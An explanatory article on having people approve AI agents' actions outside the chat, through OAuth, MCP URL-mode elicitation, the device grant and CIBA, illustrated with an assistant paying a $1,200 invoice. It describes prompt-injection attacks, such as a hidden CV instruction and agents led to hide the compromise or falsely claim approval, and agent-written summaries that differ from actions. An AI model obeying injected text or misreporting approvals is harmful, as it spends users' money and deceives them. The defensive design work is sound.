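# Out-of-band approval of AI agent actions: separate browser sessions and OAuth

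## What is out-of-band approval, and what does OAuth contribute to it?

Out-of-band approval is a security arrangement in which a person allows or refuses a request through a different channel from the one that carried it. For example, a bank may send a prompt to a customer's phone before releasing a transfer ordered on a laptop. The same arrangement can be applied to AI agents, which are language models that act for a person by calling tools that may send mail, change files or move money. An agent runs inside an AI client, such as a chat application or a coding tool, and nearly all communication between the agent and the person passes through that client. Under out-of-band approval, the agent must wait while the approver, the person with authority over the matter, decides on a web page that the AI client neither renders nor controls.

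OAuth provides most of the mechanism for out-of-band approval. It is the web's standard way to let one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. When someone connects a calendar app to an online account, for example, the browser usually opens the account provider's site, the person signs in there and clicks "Allow", and the browser returns to the app.

One example will serve throughout. Dana asks an assistant in a chat application to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,200. The assistant finds the invoice in Dana's mail, reads the amount and account number, and sends a payment order to the online payment service that Dana's firm uses. The service will not release the money until Dana approves, so it needs a way to check whether she has.

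### Why a "yes" in the chat is weak evidence

The obvious way to get Dana's approval is to ask in the chat. The assistant writes "Pay the supplier $1,200?" and Dana types "yes". This is in-band approval, since the question and answer both travel through the channel that the AI client displays and can write to. It is also commonly recommended. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI clients to outside services, and its tools specification (2026) recommends that applications show confirmation prompts and that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Such prompts catch honest mistakes. If the assistant has picked up the wrong invoice, Dana may well notice.

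The payment service gets much less from the exchange, because it has no direct contact with Dana. It only receives a message from the AI client saying that Dana agreed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* rules, for instance, a server can ask the client to show the person a form, and the client reports agreement by sending back data in which the field "action" has the value "accept". Dana's click produces that message, but a bug in the client or tampering with it could produce the same message. The rules also forbid servers from relying on the client's unverified claim about who the person is, since a client can forge that too. For passwords and payment credentials, they prohibit in-client forms and require URL mode, in which the client sends the person to a web address outside the client.

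The approval request is no more reliable than the person's answer to it. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a coding agent writes the summary that the person approves, so the summary can differ from the actual action.

A careful client can do better by using ordinary program code, with no model involved, to draw the dialog, copy the payee and amount straight from the pending payment order, and accept only a real click. Dana might reasonably trust such a client. But the payment service deals with many clients and cannot tell from outside which of them work this way.

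All of this matters more because the model can't reliably tell Dana's wishes from everything else it reads. An outsider can write text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The applicant doesn't need access to the system, because the system will read the CV. Dana's assistant is exposed in the same way, because the invoice comes from outside the firm and the assistant has to read it to do its job.

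Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, SQL injection, by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for language models, which only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. He advises developers to constrain what the system can do with safeguards that don't depend on a model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) partly explains why models are so easy to mislead. Chat software labels each stretch of text with its role, such as user or tool, but experiments on models' internal states found that injected text can register as coming from the role it imitates, whatever its label. The model may therefore mistake a "yes" in the small print of a PDF for Dana's.

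*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these. The paper treats the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind because the rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. Even so, a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send that many e-mails.

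The competition's second condition is more directly relevant to Dana. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's closing message to the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. An agent compromised in this way could ask Dana a routine-sounding question about an unusual payment, or report that she had already agreed.

### OAuth's four roles

OAuth was designed to solve a different problem, password sharing. A budgeting program that wanted to read someone's bank transactions used to need the bank password, and it kept a copy. It could then do anything the account holder could. The account holder could only revoke its access by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it.

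With OAuth, the program receives a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. The token's scope limits it to a list of named permissions, such as "read transactions" or "make payments". Each service defines its own names because OAuth doesn't prescribe any. Tokens also expire, usually soon after they are issued.

OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and security practice has become stricter since. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, draft of October 2026) combines that guidance and several older documents in a single text and drops the features that turned out to be insecure.

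The draft defines four roles, all of which appear in Dana's case. Dana is the *resource owner*, someone who can grant access to a protected resource, here the firm's payment account. The AI client is the *client*, the application that requests access on her behalf. OAuth uses this word for any such application, wherever it runs. The payment service's programming interface, which holds the account and carries out orders, is the *resource server*. The *authorization server* authenticates Dana, obtains her decision and issues tokens. The payment service may run this server itself or leave it to another company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) divides the roles in the same way. The AI client's MCP component is the client, and the MCP server, which offers the payment tool, is the resource server.

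Dana also has a session with the payment service. When she signs in on its website, the site stores a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site recognises her browser by the cookie and treats her as signed in. This signed-in state is the session, and it is tied to that browser. Dana signs in to the chat application separately, through its maker, and the application has no copy of the payment service's cookie.

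### The authorization code flow

Suppose Dana connected the assistant to the payment service last month. The two programs would have used OAuth's authorization code flow. Before that, the AI client would have registered with the authorization server, which gave it an identifier and recorded the exact web address to send responses to.

1. Redirect. The AI client makes up a long random string, the *code verifier*, and keeps it. From this it computes a *code challenge*:

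   code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The client then opens the authorization server's address in Dana's browser and attaches its identifier, the scope it is requesting, the challenge, the return address and, optionally, a random value called *state*. The client already has all of these values because it wrote the request.

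2. Login. The authorization server authenticates Dana by password or passkey, or by recognising a session that is already open in her browser. The client sees nothing of this and does not learn which method the server used.

3. Consent. A page from the authorization server names the assistant and the permissions it wants, and Dana allows or refuses. The client sees neither the page nor the click.

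4. Code. The authorization server sends the browser back to the return address. If Dana agreed, the address now carries an *authorization code*, along with the state value and the server's own identifier. If she refused, it carries the error "access_denied". This is the first the client hears of the outcome. The code works once, and the draft recommends a life of ten minutes at most.

5. Token. The client contacts the authorization server directly, without the browser, and presents the code and the code verifier. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the first step. If they match, it returns an access token and perhaps a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens. The client now holds the token and attaches it to every request it makes to the payment service.

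The state value protects the step where Dana's browser brings the answer back to the client. Without it, a third party could get her browser to deliver an answer from a flow she never started, and her assistant might end up connected to a stranger's account. The client therefore ties the state value to her browser session and rejects any answer that comes back without it.

The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the code. Somebody who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the verifier, which never passed through the browser. An attacker also cannot insert a stolen code into someone else's flow, because the verifier there will not match. Hardt and colleagues require PKCE with one narrow exception, and they let clients use it in place of the protection that the state parameter used to provide, if the server supports PKCE.

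Both devices protect an honest client from outsiders, but they don't restrain the client itself, which may not be trustworthy when an agent tries to pay an invoice. The second and third steps help with that. Dana signs in and decides at the authorization server, so the AI client never holds her password or records her decision. It also can't make up a valid authorization code, because the draft requires that an attacker's chance of guessing one be no greater than 2<sup>-128</sup>. An agent deceived by text in an invoice could therefore claim in the chat that Dana agreed, but it couldn't produce the code that her agreement would have generated.

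This depends on where the page opens. Many phone apps used to show the login page in an embedded browser window, which let the app copy passwords and cookies. The draft now requires installed apps to use an external browser. An agent that operates Dana's own browser poses much of the same risk.

OAuth's value for out-of-band approval also depends on the authorization server asking the user. Hardt and colleagues let the server establish approval by other means, and let it skip the consent page on a repeat visit if it is sure of the client's identity. If Dana is already logged in, the whole flow can then pass in a flicker of the browser window, so an authorization code does not prove that she read anything during that flow.

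### Standing access and approval of one action

Dana allowed the assistant to "make payments" last month, but that consent isn't approval of today's invoice. The resulting token works equally well for $1,200, for $12,000, or for forty payments in one night. Its expiry helps only a little, because the client can use the refresh token to get another without Dana present. This is standing access, which is permission given in advance for a whole class of actions. The payment service now requires approval of a single payment, with a specific amount and payee.

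OAuth tends towards standing access because it saves work on every call. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates the rules when it issues a token, and afterwards the resource server need only check that the token is valid and covers the request. This also means that Dana decides before anybody has seen the invoice.

Even a consent page that appears at the moment of payment may grant a general permission instead of approving that one payment. Suppose Dana first let the assistant only read transactions. When it tries to pay, the MCP server returns an "insufficient scope" error naming the missing permission. Under the step-up procedure in the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, the AI client then sends Dana back to the authorization server to request the new permission along with all those it had requested before. Dana will probably feel that she is approving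 the payment, but she is giving the assistant the power to make payments, on top of everything she had already granted.

The OAuth 2.1 draft lets a resource server apply its own rules and refuse a request that the token covers, so the payment service can hold the $1,200 until Dana responds. The draft also recommends limiting tokens to particular resources and actions, and points to an extension field, "authorization_details", for specifying them.

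*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, by Auth0, a company that sells authorization servers, describes how an approval might work. An agent that wants to buy stock sends the authorization server a request describing the purchase. The server contacts the user directly through a flow called CIBA, then passes the user's decision to the agent, which proceeds only if the user approved. Auth0 concludes that even a compromised agent cannot carry out a sensitive action without approval. That is true only if something other than the agent enforces the wait, because a compromised agent that already holds a token good for any purchase can buy without asking. In Dana's case, the payment service must withhold the money until it receives the user's answer from an authorization server it trusts.

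Asking for approval every time also has a drawback. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, predicts that as agents spread, people will face thousands of authorization requests and begin approving them by reflex. Granting broad permission in advance avoids that but conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more access than its task requires. A payment service might compromise by giving the assistant standing permission to pay anything under $100 and holding larger payments for approval. For a $1,200 invoice, it would then need a record that Dana, signed in on a page outside the chat, allowed this payment to this account once. Ordinary OAuth consent does not create such a record.

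## How does an AI client send a person to an approval page?

Dana has to make her decision on the payment service's own web page, but she is looking at the chat, where only her AI client can show her anything. So the service sends the client the page's address with a request to open it in her browser. Her answer then goes from the browser to the service without passing through the client.

In MCP, a server's request for something from the user is called an *elicitation*, and a URL mode elicitation opens a web page. The steps below follow the protocol's July 2026 revision, as described in its elicitation rules and *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They assume the payment service runs its own MCP server.

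1. Tool call. The assistant calls the payment tool with the supplier's account number and the amount, $1,200. The client attaches a list of the features it supports, as it must on every request. If URL mode isn't on the list, the server may not use it.

2. Request for input. The server records a pending payment but keeps the money where it is. It replies with an `InputRequiredResult`, which tells the client that the call needs something more before it can finish. The reply contains the mode ("url"), the address of the approval page and a short message explaining why Dana should go there. It can also contain `requestState`, a string that only the server needs to understand. The first request ends here, and no connection has to stay open.

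3. Consent to open the page. The client shows Dana the message and the address and asks whether to open it.

4. Browser. If she agrees, the client opens the page in her browser. She signs in if necessary, reads the details of the payment, and approves or refuses it.

5. Retry. The client sends the tool call again under a new request number. It adds Dana's response from the third step, "accept", and returns `requestState` exactly as it received it. The server checks whether she has decided. If she has approved, it releases the money and returns the result. If she is still reading, it can hold the request open or send another `InputRequiredResult`.

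### What "accept" means

The "accept" in the last step means only that Dana agreed to open the page. In the protocol's diagram, the client sends it just after opening the browser, before she has done anything there. If she then refuses the payment or closes the tab, the client will still have reported "accept". The other two possible responses, "decline" and "cancel", also refer to opening the page.

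The server should release the money only after it finds, in its own records, an approval that arrived from Dana's browser. If it released the money on receiving "accept", it would be relying on the client's report that she approved, just as if she had typed "yes" in the chat. When a client forges an "accept", the server finds no decision in its records and keeps waiting.

The client can only learn the outcome by retrying. The server can send an `InputRequiredResult` that contains `requestState` and no new question, which lets the client retry at once without prompting Dana again. The rules don't set an interval between retries, but they recommend that clients give people a way to retry or cancel by hand. FastMCP, a Python toolkit for MCP, stops after ten rounds by default, according to *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from the web hosting company Vercel. A client that retries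 quickly could easily reach that limit while the approver is still checking the invoice.

### What the server keeps in requestState

Large services run many copies of the same server, so the retry may reach a different copy from the one that handled the first call. `requestState` carries information from the first copy to the second through the client, which could alter it. The server must therefore treat the string as if an attacker had written it. If the contents affect what anyone is allowed to do, the server must protect them with a cryptographic check that detects any change. The official Python toolkit does this automatically, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains.

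Model Context Protocol recommends including the signed-in user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest in the protected string. The digest is a short fingerprint computed from the original request's important details. If the first call was for $1,200 and the retry is for $12,000, the digests differ and the server rejects the retry.

The same string can still pass these checks twice before it expires, so a client that repeats the last step might pay the supplier again. The protocol leaves it to the server to enforce single use, so the payment service has to mark the pending payment as completed in its own database.

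The server also needs the database to store Dana's decision. It writes `requestState` before she sees the page, so the string can identify the pending payment but can't contain her answer. The protocol lets servers ask for input without storing anything between requests, but a server that asks for approval on a web page has to store the answer somewhere.

### Form mode

Form mode follows the same sequence without the browser. The server specifies the form's fields, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices. The client displays the form and sends the answers back in the retry, so everything Dana enters passes through the client.

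Whether the model also sees the answers depends on the client. The Vercel guide describes form data as passing through the model's context, the text it works from. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, presents elicitation as a way to keep the data out of that context. The protocol guarantees only that the client can see the data, but that is enough to make a form no better evidence of approval than a "yes" in the chat.

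MCP's ban on collecting secrets through forms doesn't cover a plain "yes", so a server may ask for approval in a form. It may also set a default value, which clients should pre-fill, so Dana could see an "approve" box that is already ticked. The announcement of the July revision quotes Supabase, a database company, which plans to use elicitation to check with the user before its tools create a paid project or run a query that deletes data (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

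For many such actions a form is probably good enough, and the person doesn't have to open a browser. But MCP doesn't require a service to use the stronger method, URL mode, when the stakes are high. It is up to the payment service to require it for a $1,200 transfer.

### Rules for handling the address

In URL mode, a person follows a link that a remote server supplied. Much fraud starts the same way, so the protocol sets requirements for both the client and the server.

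The client must show Dana which server sent the request and the full address of the page, and get Dana's consent before opening the page. It should highlight the domain, because a long address can begin with a familiar name but belong to someone else. It should also warn about suspicious addresses, such as those containing Punycode, an encoding for international characters that can make one domain resemble another.

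The client must not fetch the page beforehand, or even its title. Chat applications often fetch links to show a preview, but doing so here would contact a site Dana hadn't agreed to visit and might use up a single-use link.

When the client opens the page, it must do so in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading the contents or seeing what Dana types. Codex opens a browser, according to Vaughan. On an iPhone, an app can use either of two Apple components to show a web page inside the app. SFSafariViewController keeps the page's contents private from the app, while WKWebView lets the app inspect them. The protocol lists SFSafariViewController as a good choice and WKWebView as a bad one, although the two may look much alike to the user.

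Opening an address can itself be dangerous. For OAuth addresses, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients to accept only HTTPS, or HTTP for local testing. It also forbids them from passing the address to a command shell, which might run part of it as a command.

Servers shouldn't put clickable links in forms, and clients shouldn't make links clickable anywhere except in the address field of a URL-mode request. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), who proposed URL mode in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, explain that this lets a client treat a link anywhere else as suspect. The client can then show the full consent prompt for every link it allows.

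The server must leave personal information and credentials out of the address, because the client sees the address and may log it. It also must not supply a link that is already signed in to Dana's account, like those often e-mailed to save people from typing a password, because a malicious client could open the link itself and act as Dana. The payment service can put a random reference to the pending payment in the address, and the page must then identify who is viewing it, usually from the browser session.

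The payment service can't check whether the client has followed these rules. A client that declares support for URL mode might still open the page in a window that it can read. The server's own precautions still work in that case, so the address reveals little and the client can't approve the payment merely by having the link.

### When the MCP server needs another company's data

Suppose the payment service compares the supplier's invoice with a purchase order in Dana's accounting software, which another company runs. The process now involves two separate OAuth relationships.

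In the first relationship, which Dana set up last month, the payment service's MCP server is the resource server. In the second, the MCP server is the OAuth client, and the accounting company's programming interface is the resource server. The second relationship needs its own token, which the AI client must never have access to.

URL mode exists partly to set up the second relationship. When Dana's assistant calls the payment tool, the MCP server returns the address of a "connect" page on its own site. That page first confirms that the person in the browser is Dana, then redirects her to the accounting company's authorization server. Dana signs in there and allows the payment service to read her purchase orders. The MCP server then exchanges the authorization code for a token, which it stores under Dana's identity. When the client retries the tool call, the MCP server uses the stored token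 to fetch the purchase order.

The rules forbid servers from using URL mode to authorize an AI client's access to an MCP server. The client gets that access through the ordinary OAuth flow, and nothing that happens on the connect page changes its token.

Barbettini and Dawson rejected two shortcuts that might tempt developers. In one, the MCP server forwards the AI client's token to the accounting company. In the other, the AI client obtains an accounting token and hands it to the MCP server. In his slides on the design, *URL Elicitation deep dive*, Barbettini writes that the MCP server "is not a magical tunnel". The general name for the problem is *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server and passes it on to another service.

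Each OAuth token has an intended recipient, called its audience, and the ban protects this basic feature. If the accounting company accepted tokens meant for the payment service, a thief who stole one from the payment service could use it to read Dana's accounts as well. Model Context Protocol adds that forwarded tokens can bypass limits that a service places on particular callers, and that logs may attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

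Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the AI client to use a field called `resource` to name the server it wants a token for. The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and must use a separate token when it calls another company's service.

Connecting the accounting software only gives the payment service ongoing access to purchase orders, so the service still has to show Dana a page about the $1,200 payment itself.

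### What changed in July 2026

Barbettini and Dawson submitted their proposal, SEP-1036, in July 2025, when MCP servers could ask users for information only through forms. They wanted a safe way to collect passwords and keys, take payments, and connect to other companies' services. They warned that without one, servers would resort to makeshift methods such as asking for secret keys in a form.

They also considered having the AI client handle these tasks itself. For payments, that would have required every client to meet the card industry's security standards. For access to other services, it would have led back to token passthrough.

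The November 2025 revision of the protocol added URL mode. In that version, the server could send the client a URL-mode request during a tool call, over a connection that stayed open. Each request carried an `elicitationId`, and when Dana finished on the web page, the server could send a completion notice with the same identifier. Alternatively, the server could reject the tool call with error -32042, which listed the pages she had to visit before the client tried again.

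The July 2026 revision removed the identifier, the completion notice and the error code because the whole protocol became *stateless*. Each MCP request now contains everything a server needs to interpret it. Model Context Protocol attributes the change to demand from developers who wanted their servers to be more reliable and easier to scale. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* explains that the completion notice no longer fit the design because servers no longer start requests of their own. It adds that a server that still needs an identifier can put one in `requestState`.

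The security of an approval hardly changes, because the notice only told the client that something had finished, and the server never used it as evidence. The notice was also optional, and clients already had to cope if it didn't arrive. Dana may notice a delay, though. Under the old version, the chat could resume as soon as she clicked "Approve" if the server sent the notice. Now it resumes when the client next retries, or when the server answers a retry it has been holding open.

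That last option is somewhat at odds with the original proposal, in which Barbettini and Dawson argued against making the server wait because a payment or sign-in can take minutes and some people never finish. The July revision also has an extension for long jobs, called Tasks, in which the server returns a handle and the client periodically checks progress. Tasks may suit approvals that take hours.

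Agent Client Protocol (2026), the announcement of a separate standard for connecting code editors to coding agents, declared both form mode and URL mode stable in the same month but kept the completion notice as an optional message.

### Which clients support URL mode?

Support is uneven. Vercel compiled the following picture in August 2026 from clients' documentation, release notes and source code.

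| Client | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Documented, but an open bug report describes it failing |
| Cursor | Yes | Not documented |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Not documented |
| Goose | Yes | No |
| Vercel AI SDK | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | No | No |
| Claude.ai | No | No |

Most of these are programmers' tools. The only general chat application on the list, Claude.ai, supported neither mode, which is a problem for someone in Dana's position. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, the official community-maintained list, is less useful here because it uses one label for both elicitation modes.

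A client can support URL mode without supporting the July message flow. The *MCP compatibility matrix* from Zuplo, a company that sells gateways for such services, covers 22 clients and development kits. On July 31, three days after the new revision was released, only two of them, a testing tool and the official Python kit, used it.

Others have started to follow. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) promised a gradual rollout across its products. By mid-August, Vaughan's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) reported that Codex offered the new revision as an option and had connected the retry mechanism to its approval system. Servers moved faster, with GitHub (2026) announcing support in its MCP server five days before the official release. GitHub expected more remote servers to adopt elicitation as a result.

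For now, a payment service that wants to reach many clients needs to handle both versions. It sends the request to older clients over the open connection and returns an `InputRequiredResult` to newer ones.

The service also needs a plan for clients without URL mode. Vercel generally advises building form mode first and treating URL mode as optional. That makes sense for a missing delivery date, but for Dana's payment it would give clients without URL mode a weaker check, and an attacker would have a reason to use one of those clients. The service would do better to refuse the call with the MCP error that names the missing feature, or to keep holding the money and contact Dana another way.

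### CHEQ and AAuth

Two other proposals send the person away from the agent to make a decision. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and not official standards.

CHEQ, whose draft expired in April 2026, handles the decision through a confirmation server. A signed object describes the agent's proposed action, and the person confirms or refuses that action before it happens. CHEQ also lets the person supply details that a tool needs without revealing them to the agent, much as URL mode does with passwords. It is designed to work inside existing agent protocols, including MCP.

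AAuth, which reached draft 11 in September 2026, adds a *person server*, which handles consent on the person's behalf. When a request needs the person's attention, the agent receives an interaction URL and a pending URL. It sends the person to the interaction URL and checks the pending URL until the outcome is ready. The agent can therefore find out what Dana decided without sending the payment order again, whereas an MCP client has to repeat the payment call.

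## How does approval work when the person is on another device?

URL mode only works while Dana is at a screen where the AI client can open a browser. Suppose instead her assistant runs on a server and checks the firm's mail every hour. The supplier's invoice arrives on a Friday evening, when Dana is on a train with her phone and the chat application on her office computer is closed. The assistant can still send the payment order, and the payment service can still hold the $1,200, but the client has nowhere to open the approval page.

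*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, traces the problem to OAuth, which assumes that a person is present to consent. Agents often act long after their user's last session, so people need a way to approve actions without an open session. South also judges that OAuth 2.1 works well for agents that operate alongside their user within a single trust domain, such as one company, but may fall short when agents work asynchronously.

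Two OAuth extensions let a person approve or deny a request on a second device. In the device grant, the person copies a short code from one screen to another, while in CIBA the authorization server contacts the person.

### The device grant

*OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (RFC 8628; Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) is meant for devices such as televisions and printers, which lack a browser or a decent keyboard. A coding agent in a text-only terminal on a rented server has much the same limitation. Dana can read the terminal but can't open a web page in it, so she opens the page on her phone.

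1. Request. The client sends the authorization server its identifier and the scope it wants.

2. Codes. The server replies with two codes and a web address. The *device code* is long, and only the client uses it. The *user code* is short, such as WDJB-MJHT, and Dana will type it into the *verification page* at the address. The reply also gives the codes' lifetime, which is 30 minutes in the specification's example.

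3. Display. The client shows Dana the address and the user code. It can add a QR code that opens the page with the user code already filled in, but it must still display the user code so that she can compare the two screens.

4. Decision. Dana opens the page on her phone, signs in and enters the code. The server tells her what she is about to authorize, and she allows or refuses it.

5. Polling. Meanwhile the client keeps asking the server for a token, presenting the device code each time. It must wait five seconds between requests unless the server sets another interval. Until Dana decides, the server answers "authorization_pending", or "slow_down" if it wants the client to wait five seconds longer each time. Polling ends when the client receives a token, "access_denied" or "expired_token".

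The phone and the client each communicate only with the server, so the client has to poll for the answer. In the authorization code flow, Dana's browser carries the answer back to the client instead. Here, only the user code links Dana's decision to the client's request.

### How hard is a user code to guess?

A code that people type on a phone has to be short, which makes it easier to guess than OAuth's other secrets. Denniss and colleagues suggest an alphabet of 20 consonants, because codes without vowels won't accidentally spell words. Eight such letters give

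20<sup>8</sup> = 25,600,000,000 possible codes

log<sub>2</sub>(20<sup>8</sup>) = 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(20) ≈ 8 × 4.32 ≈ 34.6 bits

Each bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the server allows five guesses before the code expires, the chance that one of them is right is

5 ÷ 25,600,000,000 = 1 in 5,120,000,000

The limit of five guesses comes from a target that the specification borrows from encryption, a success rate of at most 2<sup>-32</sup>, or about 1 in 4.29 billion. A sixth guess would raise the chance to 1 in 4.27 billion, just above the target. The specification also gives an example of a nine-digit code, which is easier for people whose keyboards don't use the Latin alphabet. Five guesses at a nine-digit code would have a 1 in 200 million chance of success.

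These odds are for guessing one particular code. If a server has 10,000 codes pending, five random guesses have about a 1 in 512,000 chance of matching one of them, so the server should limit total guesses across all codes as well as guesses for each one.

Someone who guesses correctly signs in as themselves and approves the request, which connects the client to their own account. This doesn't give them access to Dana's account, but Dana's assistant might then send the firm's invoices to a stranger.

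### Where the device grant falls short

The device grant doesn't help Dana on the train, because she has to see the screen that shows the code. The specification also advises clients to start the flow only when the user prompts them, to avoid needless polling. An agent that starts the flow on its own at night would go against that advice, and the code would probably expire before anybody read it.

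The standard request also has no field for a payee or an amount. It specifies a scope, so Dana would be giving the assistant general permission to make payments, as with ordinary OAuth consent.

*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan) recommends the device grant only when technical constraints rule out the alternatives. It advises against using the grant for sensitive or high-value resources, because an attacker can start the flow and trick someone else into entering the code. The grant may still be reasonable for connecting a terminal-based agent to a low-risk service, but a $1,200 payment should use a different approval method.

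### CIBA, with Dana's payment

CIBA stands for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, where a backchannel is a direct connection between two programs that bypasses the person's browser. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA for the OpenID Foundation. Some vendors call it RFC 9126 on their pages, but that is the number of a different OAuth extension, Pushed Authorization Requests.

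The CIBA specification's examples include a call-centre worker who needs to authenticate a caller, and a shopper at a till who approves a payment on their phone. The person approving a request doesn't have to control the device where it begins, so CIBA is well suited to agents.

Any registered program can be the client in CIBA. In Dana's case, the payment service is a sensible choice because it is holding the money and has the exact payment order. Suppose it leaves authentication to another company's authorization server.

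1. Request. The payment service authenticates itself to the authorization server and sends a request directly to it. The request contains a scope, a hint that identifies Dana, a short *binding message* such as "PAY-1200.00-USD-INV-4471", and the lifetime that the service would like, say one hour.

2. Acknowledgement. The server replies at once with an `auth_req_id`, a random identifier for this request, and says when it will expire. The payment service stores the identifier with the pending payment.

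3. Notification. The server uses the hint to find Dana's record and contacts her phone with a push notification, an email or a text message.

4. Decision. Dana authenticates on the phone, reads the request, and approves or refuses it.

5. Result. If she approves, the payment service receives an access token and an *ID token*, a signed statement of who authenticated. It checks that the ID token names Dana, finds the payment stored with the `auth_req_id`, and releases the money.

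The assistant has no part in these steps. It can't write the message on Dana's phone, and it never receives a token from the exchange. It gets the result when it next retries the payment call or checks on the task.

The AI client could send the CIBA request instead and present the resulting token to the payment service. Identity providers often describe this arrangement for agents. It is less work for the payment service, but the AI client writes the message and holds the token, so the payment service has to check carefully what that token allows.

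### The hint

In CIBA, the client tells the server who the person is, whereas in an ordinary login the person does this themselves. The client's request must therefore contain exactly one hint that identifies the person. The hint can be a plain identifier, such as an email address or phone number, an ID token that the server issued earlier to the same client, or a separate token that identifies the person.

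The hint determines whose phone receives the approval request, so the payment service should take it from its own record of who may approve payments from the account. If the service accepted a name from the assistant, a compromised assistant could pick a careless colleague.

Email addresses are also easy to find, so a malicious client could pester Dana with requests. As an optional defence, CIBA lets the server require a *user code*, a secret like a PIN that the client must supply before the server will contact Dana. It is unrelated to the device grant's user code. Fernandez and colleagues forbid clients from storing the code, so they have to ask Dana for it every time, which an agent can't do while she is away. The specification says that servers should waive the code for clients that don't use fixed identifiers, which gives the payment service a reason to use an earlier ID token as the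 hint.

### The binding message

CIBA was designed for a person who can see both devices. A shop's till and the customer's phone might both display "W4SCT", so the customer knows that the prompt belongs to this purchase. Dana can't make that comparison on the train because the assistant has no screen in front of her.

For agents, the message now describes the action. Ping Identity, another identity provider, describes a bank that starts a transfer and summarises it in the binding message of a push notification. In *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, an agent asks to buy 35 Nvidia shares, and the message includes the price per share and the $5,000 total.

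Not every server would accept that message. Auth0's *Email Notifications with CIBA* limits the message to 64 characters, chosen from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. WSO2's example has 77 characters and includes a dollar sign, which isn't on Auth0's list. Curity's *Backchannel-authentication (Section)* gives a default limit of 10,000 characters. The Janssen Project, which makes open-source identity software, lets administrators set a pattern that every message must match, to control what a client can put on someone's phone.

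Such a control is useful because the client writes the message. If the client is the agent's own software, the message has the same weakness that Weng found in agent-written summaries, but Dana sees it on her phone in a notification from a company she trusts. A payment service can avoid this by filling in the message from its own pending order. Some servers also accept structured transaction details, which can carry more than a short line of text.

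### Poll, ping and push

The client chooses one of three ways to get the result when it registers.

With *poll*, the client repeatedly sends requests to the server, as in the device grant. The server can hold each request open for up to 30 seconds, which reduces traffic.

With *ping*, the server notifies the client that the result is ready by sending the `auth_req_id` to a web address the client registered. The server includes a secret that the client supplied with its original request, so the client can recognise a genuine notification. The client then collects the tokens itself.

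With *push*, the server sends the tokens themselves to that address. This saves a step, but the client doesn't have to authenticate to collect them, so a mistake in the registered address could deliver them to someone else. The ID token includes cryptographic hashes of the other tokens so the client can detect tampering.

Ping and push need a client that can receive incoming web requests. A payment service can do that, but an application on a laptop usually can't. The choice between polling and these modes matters most for long waits. A client that polls every five seconds for 72 hours makes 51,840 requests, while with ping the server sends one notification and the client makes one request to collect the result.

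### Auth0

Auth0 recommends CIBA for agents that need approval to complete a purchase, read health records or deploy software. Auth0 contacts the user by push notification or email.

With push, the user approves in Auth0's Guardian app or in a company's own app built with the same software. Auth0's *User Authentication with CIBA* notes that this needs no browser or prior login. With email, the user follows a link to a web page, signs in if necessary, and approves or denies the request there. The page rejects anyone who signs in as a user other than the one named in the hint.

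If a company has enabled both push and email, requests that last up to 300 seconds go by push and those that last from 301 seconds to 72 hours go by email, according to Auth0's *Configure Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*. Auth0 prefers push because email is more exposed to phishing. Dana might easily miss a five-minute window on a train, so the payment service would have to use email to give her the evening to respond. Auth0 also falls back to email when a user hasn't enrolled a phone for push.

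Auth0 allows CIBA only for first-party clients (applications that belong to the organisation that runs the Auth0 account) that can keep a credential secret. An outside company's chat application therefore couldn't send the request to the payment service's Auth0 server, so the payment service would have to send it.

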